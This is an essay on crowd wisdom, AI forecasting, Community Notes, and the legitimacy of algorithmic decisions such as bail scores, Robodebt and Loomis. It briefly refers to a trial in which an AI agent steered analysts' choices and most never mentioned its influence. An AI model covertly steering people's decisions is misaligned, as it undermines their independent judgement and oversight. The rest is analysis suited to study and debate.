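In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how likely a majority vote is to be right. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same probability of picking the right one, and that the voters' mistakes are independent. If that probability is above 50 percent, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows and approaches 100 percent. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

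If *p* is below 50 percent, adding voters makes the result worse. When each voter is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. Voters can be wrong more often than right when a wrong answer is tempting. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because they have heard of it and not of Harrisburg. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed also asking people how they expect others to answer. If 65 percent say yes but people expected 75 percent to, "no" has more support than expected. This suggests the minority knows something the majority doesn't, so the method picks "no".

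Numerical estimates follow a rule that needs no assumptions about skill or independence:

Crowd error = average individual error − diversity

The crowd's estimate is the average guess, and the error of any guess or estimate is its squared distance from the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and the crowd's estimate. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 125 and 125. The crowd's estimate is then 105.

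| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the average guess (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 625 |
| 90 | 100 | 225 |
| 125 | 625 | 400 |
| 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 437.5 | 412.5 |

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Here that is 437.5 − 412.5 = 25, the square of the crowd's 5-point miss. The rule always holds because each person's miss is the crowd's miss plus the difference between that person's guess and the crowd's, and those differences add up to zero.

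The crowd's squared error can therefore never exceed the average squared error of its members, but it can exceed the best member's. If the true value were 100 and the guesses were 80, 90, 95 and 95, the crowd's estimate would be 90 and its squared error 100, while two members would have squared errors of 25. All four guessed too low, so their errors couldn't cancel out.

### A hundred people with one adviser

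Averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, with no general tendency to guess high or low, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.3, 100 judges count as about 3.26 independent ones. A million would count as only 3.33.

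An AI can make each person's estimate more accurate while making the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people make independent estimates that are typically off by 20, so that their average is typically off by 2. They all then consult the same AI, whose errors are typically 10, and move 80 percent of the way towards its answer, which is the best weight for someone deciding alone. Each person's typical error falls from 20 to about 9, but the crowd's rises from 2 to about 8, because every estimate now shares the AI's error and averaging can't remove it. Averaging the 100 estimates now reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.25 independent ones would.

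An organisation that wants a crowd's opinion should therefore collect people's estimates before they see the AI's. Asking people afterwards to correct for the AI's influence is unlikely to work, because most analysts in the trial with the hidden coin flip never mentioned the agent that had influenced them.

Panels of AI models have the same weakness when the models make similar mistakes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pools the predictions of AI bots and compares them with those of professional forecasters. A score of 0 means the two did equally well. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.51 and teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team and all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Much of that drop comes from adding weak bots. But in the spring, ten bots did hardly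 better than two, as would be expected if their errors were correlated. One developer included xAI's model Grok in a panel because its forecasts correlate less with the others'.

### Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

A prediction market combines people's judgements into a price. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 40 cents, someone who thinks the event is 50 percent likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Buying pushes the price up, and people who think the event is less likely push it down by selling. The price settles when nobody wants to stake more money, and observers read it as a probability. Confident traders can bet more, and those who are often wrong lose money, so traders' judgements carry unequal weight without anyone judging their expertise.

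The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 why a price can reflect more information than any one office could gather. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, and it is scattered among people who may not be able to put it into a report. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less, though few of them know what happened. In a prediction market, a port worker who sees ships queuing can move the price of a contract on late deliveries by trading, without having to convince an economist.

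In a forecasting tournament, an organiser writes a question with an exact rule for settling it, and participants give probabilities that they can revise as news arrives. The organiser can pool these forecasts by taking the median. Once the outcome is known, each forecast is often graded by its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

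Tournaments also find the best forecasters in a crowd. In contests that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, most of whom were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

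Market prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the platform's price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, with the price on the due date. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. This comparison is slightly unfair because the forecasters hadn't seen the later price. But about three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard also did no better than they would have by copying the earlier price they were shown.

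The benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Most of the models' apparent skill on such questions therefore came from the crowd.

Markets also give people reasons to behave badly. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes traders who exploit wording that doesn't match a question's ordinary meaning, and rare cases of people threatening journalists to suppress information that would make them lose a bet. A rich trader can distort a price, at least until others bet enough to correct it. Markets can also only settle bets on observable outcomes. A market can price the chance of a recession if a certain party wins, but it can't show that the party would cause one, because a weak economy might be why the party won.

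AI systems now trade in prediction markets too. A developer behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. His co-founder expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If they do, prices could become more accurate while drawing on fewer people's knowledge. But the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected all the relevant information, nobody would have a reason to pay for more. Traders who mostly copy the price therefore depend on others to gather new information.

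### AI forecasters against superforecasters

AI systems overtook the general public at forecasting before they rivaled the superforecasters. The public's median forecast fell from second place on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd a year later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

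The human baseline in that comparison comes from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment also noted that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, though the superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

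Live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. In each Metaculus season below, a team of professionals and a team of the best bots answered the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
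| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Human professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. But in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Together, these results put the best AI systems about level with the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

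AI forecasters get their results partly by doing more research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, concedes that AI lacks the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. But people often use that sense to avoid analysis that would take too long, and an AI can do the analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. AI forecasts are also much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars for ten minutes' work. Small charities and town councils could now get forecasts they would never have commissioned from people.

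AI forecasters are less proven on other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change crime rates if a government adopted it. Nobody has had time to test them on forecasts that run for decades. Both they and human superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with Claude in November. One such miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that people and AIs share a method that fails on this subject, a problem that averaging their forecasts wouldn't fix.

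### Wikipedia

Wikipedia doesn't average anything. Its contributors change one another's text until an article survives:

1. Anyone can edit most articles, and the change usually appears at once.
2. The site keeps every earlier version, so another editor can undo a bad change in seconds.
3. Editors who disagree argue on a discussion page, where the rules require published sources and a fair account of the main views in them.
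4. If they can't settle it, volunteer administrators can lock the page or block people from editing.

Wikipedia stays usable even though anyone can edit it, partly because undoing vandalism takes less work than committing it. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 pairs of science articles, and they found about four mistakes per article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopaedia Britannica. Britannica disputed the method. Disagreement among editors also seems to help. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found in 2019 that articles by politically mixed groups of editors scored higher on Wikipedia's own quality scale than articles by like-minded groups.

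Public review fails when nobody checks a claim or when everyone who checks it agrees. In 2005 an English Wikipedia article falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and the claim stayed up for about four months. On the much smaller Croatian Wikipedia, a group of administrators slanted articles towards nationalist views for about a decade, according to a 2021 report for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites. The administrators could block editors who objected, which kept the public from correcting the articles.

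### Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. In the pilot version of this programme, Community Notes, the notes with the most "helpful" ratings won. As Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain, that let people reward notes by their own political side. X then adopted a *bridging* algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree:

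1. The algorithm uses past ratings to place each rater on a scale, with people who tend to rate alike close together. Nobody has to tell it how anyone votes.
2. It separates each note's ratings into a part that depends on the raters' positions and a part that doesn't.
3. X shows the note under the post if the second part is high enough.

Suppose 80 raters sit at +1 on the scale and 20 at −1, and they rate two notes.

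| | Helpful, according to the 80 | Helpful, according to the 20 | Helpful, all raters | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 52.5% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A simple count favours note A. The bridging model treats a rating as helpfulness + position × slant. For note A, helpfulness plus slant is 95 and helpfulness minus slant is 10, so helpfulness is 52.5 and slant is 42.5. Note B has no slant and wins. (The real algorithm also allows for some raters being more generous than others.)

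Bridging makes manipulation harder, because a campaign by one side mostly adds to a note's slant. But bridging measures agreement, so a true correction fails if one side won't accept it. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that X can hold back a note with dozens of mostly positive ratings if they come from raters at one end of the scale. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the watchdog NewsGuard found that 93.1 percent of the false election claims it had identified on X carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. That figure doesn't show how often the cause was disagreement among raters, and how often nobody had written a note or too few people had rated one.

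Posts with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes, and the effect was larger the sooner the note appeared, according to research that Columbia Journalism Review describes. But most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, and those that do typically take about six hours to get one, which is slow for a post that spreads in an afternoon.

### Notes written by AI

X opened the programme to AI writers in 2025. People still rate the notes, and the same algorithm decides which ones to show. R Street Institute compared the two kinds of writer from September 2025 to March 2026:

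| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to users | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Judged helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Average number of linked sources | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |

These figures don't show that AI would write a better note on the same post, because AI and human writers choose different posts. Columbia Journalism Review reports that raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

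X defends AI-written notes on the grounds that ratings are the scarce resource. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, argue that AI can produce more notes while people still decide which ones to show. The figures on ratings per note support this argument, since an hour of volunteers' rating seems to yield more visible corrections when the notes are written by AI.

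Raters can only choose among the notes they are shown, though. The writers decide which posts deserve a correction and which sources to rely on, and a handful of similar systems may overlook the same things. In May, Indicator described the people behind the AI writers as hobbyists and researchers. By October, the researcher Renée DiResta had found that X itself runs the six dominant ones, as she reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. A company that chooses both the writers and the rules for showing notes has a good deal of control over what appears to be the public's verdict.

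DiResta also found that her own AI writer had trouble with new rumours. It could check when polling places close, but not what a ballot worker was doing in a video from that morning, which someone at the local election office might know. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes a version X has tested, in which a volunteer asks for a note and an AI drafts it. This at least lets people choose which posts need a note.

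### Lippmann, Dewey and the choice of questions

Accuracy scores measure how well someone answers a question that someone else chose. In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey disagreed about how much of the choosing the public could handle.

Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that citizens know distant events only through simplified pictures in their heads, which newspapers and propagandists supply. Their jobs and families leave them no time to study subjects such as tariffs. He wanted independent experts to gather the facts for officials, and in *The Phantom Public* (1925) he limited the public's role mostly to backing or removing those in power when things went wrong. The jury theorem makes his worry precise. When most people are misled about a question, asking more of them makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. Manipulation makes this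 situation more likely, and a thousand fake accounts repeating one claim can make it look widely supported without adding any evidence.

Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis. But in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he wrote that "the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Experts lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve when nobody consults or contradicts them.

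The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how government scientists dealt with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Rain had left radioactive caesium on the farmers' hills. The scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, because they assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils. But the hills' acid, peaty soil keeps caesium available to plants, and some restrictions lasted for decades. When the scientists tested a treatment on sheep in fenced plots, farmers warned that animals used to open hills would do badly in pens and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

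An algorithm that learned from clay soils would have made the same mistake, and its accuracy on clay would have hidden the error. The public can supply the missing fact, as the farmers did, or challenge the choice of what the system measures. A bail score predicts missed court dates but not lost jobs, so a defendant who lost her job can report a loss that even a more accurate score would miss.

Lippmann's objection is weaker against Dewey's division of labour than against a simple vote. Dewey's approach asks people what they have seen and what they want, which they often know well, and leaves the technical remedy to someone else, such as a shoemaker, or to an algorithm. It's still slow, because farmers have to learn of a plan before they can object to it, so it suits policymaking better than emergencies. Whether people also have a right to be asked is a question of democratic legitimacy,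 and the answer doesn't depend on how much they know.

### How algorithms shape and deplete public knowledge

A crowd's judgements are useful partly because people make them independently, and showing people a ranking makes their judgements less independent. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. Others, split into eight groups, also saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. In those groups the popular songs became more popular, and which songs succeeded varied from group to group. The download counts therefore reflected early luck as well as taste, and a ranking trained on clicks has the same problem.

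An essay by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more broadly that feeds selecting content for relevance or entertainment can displace processes such as elections, peer review and drug trials without serving the same purpose. People have adjusted those processes over many years, so there are reasons to trust their results. If someone believes a claim about an election because it kept appearing in her feed, her reason for believing it depends on what holds attention. Bridging shows that this isn't inevitable, because it is also a ranking algorithm but selects for agreement across divisions.

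Systems that summarise public knowledge can give people less reason to contribute to it. People who get an answer from an AI model don't need to ask in public, so nobody else can read the reply. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25 percent relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, which it attributed partly to AI answers. This loss of readers will probably reduce the number of people who become editors.

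Community Notes also shrank. Indicator reports that requests for notes and the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched Grok, which users can ask whether a post is true. The timing doesn't prove that Grok was the cause, and volunteers were already leaving. Indicator found that only 29 percent of the people who started writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. Contributions were also concentrated, with the top 1 percent of authors writing almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024.

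AI writers can replace missing Community Notes more easily than the knowledge behind them. The R Street Institute found that AI writers mostly cite news organisations and professional fact-checkers, including Reuters, the BBC and AFP. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025. In September 2026 it began testing its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing the fact-checking programme there. AFP is one of Meta's fact-checkers in the region. If Meta stops paying for that work, AI writers may have fewer checked facts to cite.

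## Who may decide and who must answer for it

The scientists would have made better predictions if they had consulted the Cumbrian farmers. But even if they had been right about the soil, they couldn't have banned the sale of sheep, because only ministers acting under a statute could do that. Similarly, if an algorithm predicts missed court dates better than every judge, its accuracy doesn't give anyone the right to jail a defendant.

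### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the law should be, but he argues that knowing best is not enough to justify ruling. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy. He explained it with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound.

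He thinks every reasonable person subject to a power must be able to accept the justification for it, and reasonable people can doubt that a given group of experts knows best. Their doubts count even if the experts do know best. Economists may understand trade better than most voters, for example, but they also earn more, and a factory worker can reasonably wonder whether their income affects their advice.

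Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He has a point that numbers alone are not enough, since otherwise a majority could jail whomever it liked. But elections also give everyone a say and a regular chance to remove whoever decided badly. Estlund had already agreed, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, that a majority bosses people too, and that "what makes you boss?" sometimes has a good answer.

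In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan denies that he wants to give experts power because they are experts. He claims that incompetence is a reason to withhold power over others. Applied to bail, this is a good reason to stop relying on a judge who chooses worse than a random draw would, but not a reason to hand her decisions to a particular formula or to the agency or company that controls it.

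Some of Estlund's doubts are easier to answer for algorithms than for economists. A court can publish how many people with each score later missed a hearing, and a sceptical citizen can check the figures. But a citizen who thinks the court jails too many people may accept the figures and still object.

### What a cut-off decides

Suppose a well-calibrated score puts 1,000 defendants into four groups. If the court released everyone, 5 percent of the 400 people in the safest group would miss court or commit an offence, along with 15 percent of the next 300, 30 percent of the next 200 and 50 percent of the last 100. Suppose also that detention always prevents misconduct. The court can then choose among these policies:

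| Groups the court detains | Harmless people in jail | Misconduct by people it releases | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 175 | 175 |
| 50% risk | 50 | 125 | 175 |
| 30% and 50% risk | 190 | 65 | 255 |
| 15%, 30% and 50% risk | 445 | 20 | 465 |

Detaining the 30 percent group as well as the 50 percent group prevents 60 more incidents and jails 140 more harmless people, about 2.3 for each incident prevented. Adding the 15 percent group prevents another 45 incidents and jails another 255 harmless people, about 5.7 for each. An official who detains the 30 percent group but not the 15 percent group has therefore decided, perhaps without realising it, that preventing an incident is worth jailing 2.3 harmless people but not 5.7, and no data about defendants can show whether that is right.

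Choosing the policy with the fewest mistakes involves a value judgment, because it treats jailing a harmless person as exactly as bad as a missed hearing, and few people believe that. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about criminal trials, but if a court applied his ratio to bail, it would detain only people whose risk was above 10/11, or about 91 percent, and would therefore release all 1,000.

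With a more accurate score, a court could prevent the same number of incidents while jailing fewer harmless people, but someone would still have to choose a policy. Whoever writes the recommendation can change what happens to defendants without changing any prediction, as Kentucky's legislature did when it made judges more lenient. McKay notes that new recommendations had the opposite effect in the immigration system, where they increased detention.

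One democratic advantage of a written cut-off is that legislators can see and debate it. Every judge who decides without a score also has a cut-off, but nobody else knows what it is, and it may differ from another judge's.

### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher thinks algorithms can threaten legitimacy even when they decide well. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for rule by algorithms and models his argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts:

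1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in it and understand it to some degree.
2. Reliance on algorithms makes both harder, especially when nobody can follow how a system reached its output.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher considers two responses. Governments could *resist* by refusing to use such systems, but they would lose whatever the systems do better. Or they could *accommodate* them by helping people keep up, for example with better explanations or even by enhancing human abilities. He expects neither to succeed without putting other valuable things at risk.

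*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that Danaher overstates the role of opacity, and that opacity makes a system illegitimate only by leading to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. This seems closer to what people object to. Few citizens could follow the model behind a hurricane warning, but hardly anyone thinks the warning is illegitimate. A welfare claimant who can't find out why she owes money has a much stronger complaint, because she can't defend herself.

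Defenders of algorithms can also reply that many human decisions would also fail a test of participation and understanding, because human discretion is often opaque and arbitrary. The mid-Atlantic bail judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, and some became harsher after an unrelated violent crime. A defendant who appeared soon after such a crime had no way of knowing this.

The comparison doesn't settle the matter in the algorithm's favour, because people have long had ways of limiting a judge's power. A defendant can appeal, a judge with a personal interest has to step aside, and voters or a disciplinary body can remove her, although these procedures work poorly in a five-minute bail hearing. Judges also make different mistakes from one another, so a harsh judge harms the people in her own courtroom, whereas an error in a state's scoring rule affects everyone scored under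 it until somebody corrects it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks in *Governing the Algorithmic City* what would make algorithmic power acceptable. He focuses mostly on systems that stand between people and shape how they deal with one another, such as search engines, social media feeds and the software that monitors warehouse workers. He thinks people shouldn't simply abolish this power, and that it can be used properly if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. A company that runs a feed might meet the first condition by reducing harassment and the second by applying published rules with a right of appeal, but it would still have to show why a private firm should have the authority to govern what millions of people say to each other.

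### What the law requires

Courts and legislators have mostly tried to make procedures legitimate by keeping a human involved in the decision or by giving the person affected an explanation.

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the program's maker kept the weight of each factor a trade secret.

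The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the defendant's sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry written warnings that it is based on data about groups and that some studies have raised the question of whether it overrates the risk of minority offenders.

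The ruling protects the judge's freedom to disagree with the score. It gives the defendant much less, since he still can't see the weights. The warnings don't help the judge much, because they don't indicate how wrong the score is likely to be. She can also give independent reasons for a sentence that the score influenced, as the analysts in the farming trial gave reasons for choices that an AI agent had steered.

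Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

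The word "solely" leaves a loophole. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score and a bank clerk rejects everyone below a certain number. The agency could argue that it made no decision, and the bank could argue that a person did. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank usually can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't be required to.

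In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be enough to show her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the contract if her income had been €200 higher. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

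These judgments give people grounds to challenge a decision, and an applicant can correct errors such as a wrong address or a debt that isn't hers. They don't help her much if her data are right and the lender has simply chosen a strict cut-off.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and welfare, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by features such as the face, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

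Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. A deal that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 already applies to both kinds of system, but only when the decision counts as solely automated.

### Robodebt

Australia had no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22 when its government automated the recovery of welfare debts. The scheme that became known as Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It used no machine learning. It mainly worked by dividing a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their income each fortnight.

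Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and then claims unemployment benefit for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Robodebt would divide the $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and record earnings of $1,000 for each. She would appear to have concealed $13,000 while claiming, and would receive a demand to repay most or all of her benefit. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

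Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and welfare records as a reason to investigate. They would ask employers for payslips and work out what the person had earned each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to ask the person to explain the difference. If she didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, which might be several years old, the system could use her average fortnightly income and raise a debt. This reversed the burden of proof, since the government should have had to show that she owed the money. It also saved the government most of the work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

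Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averages alone couldn't prove a debt. The government complied in those cases but kept sending demands to other people. It didn't appeal his rulings; an appeal might have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme.

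The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt had no valid basis. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence about people who had killed themselves while facing these debts. It found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The commission referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings in a chapter that stayed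 sealed.

Recovering overpayments is a justified end, so Robodebt passes Lazar's first test. It fails the other two, because the procedure made people disprove debts that nobody had proved, and the department had no legal authority to raise debts based on averaged income. The opacity that worries Danaher played little part, because anyone who knew the rule could understand it. But many people who received a demand weren't told how the department had calculated the figure, and the people who understood the rule best had the least reason to stop its use.

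### Overseers and scapegoats

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms, for example by having an official approve each debt, can make matters worse. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 such policies and found that they share two flaws. They ask people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly, since most who override an algorithm make its decisions less accurate. They also make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a person has the final say.

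*Loomis* illustrates the second flaw. The court doubted COMPAS enough to require written warnings, but it allowed the score because a judge would make the decision. If the judge can't tell which scores are wrong, her involvement is a weak reason to allow a score that the court wouldn't trust by itself.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public and its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. A test like this might have stopped Robodebt, because the agency would have had to publish the averaging rule and defend its legality. But judges don't have to pass a comparable test before they set bail, so a strict rule for algorithms alone could protect human decisions that are worse than the algorithm's.

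The overseer may also take the blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved blame because she had neglected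 her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and federal investigators also criticised Uber for not guarding against this.

In Kentucky, blame seems to have moved in the other direction, from the judge to the legislature that recommended leniency. The difference may lie in the person's job. Someone who follows an official recommendation can point to it afterwards, but a person whose job is to catch the system's failures can't, because she missed any failure that does harm.

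If an organisation were liable for the harm its system causes, even when an operator made a mistake, it would have a reason to design work that people can do. The Robodebt commission recommended safeguards including a clear legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit them. An auditor can look across thousands of debts for patterns that an official checking a single file would not notice. People also need a quick and cheap way to appeal, and a successful appeal should lead the agency to look for the same error in other cases. The tribunal's rulings on Robodebt helped the people who appealed, but the department didn't apply them to anyone else.

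### Utah's acne prescriptions

An agency can also extend a system's authority in stages. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The patient scans her face with an app and enters her medical history. The software then scores the acne and picks from eight topical treatments.

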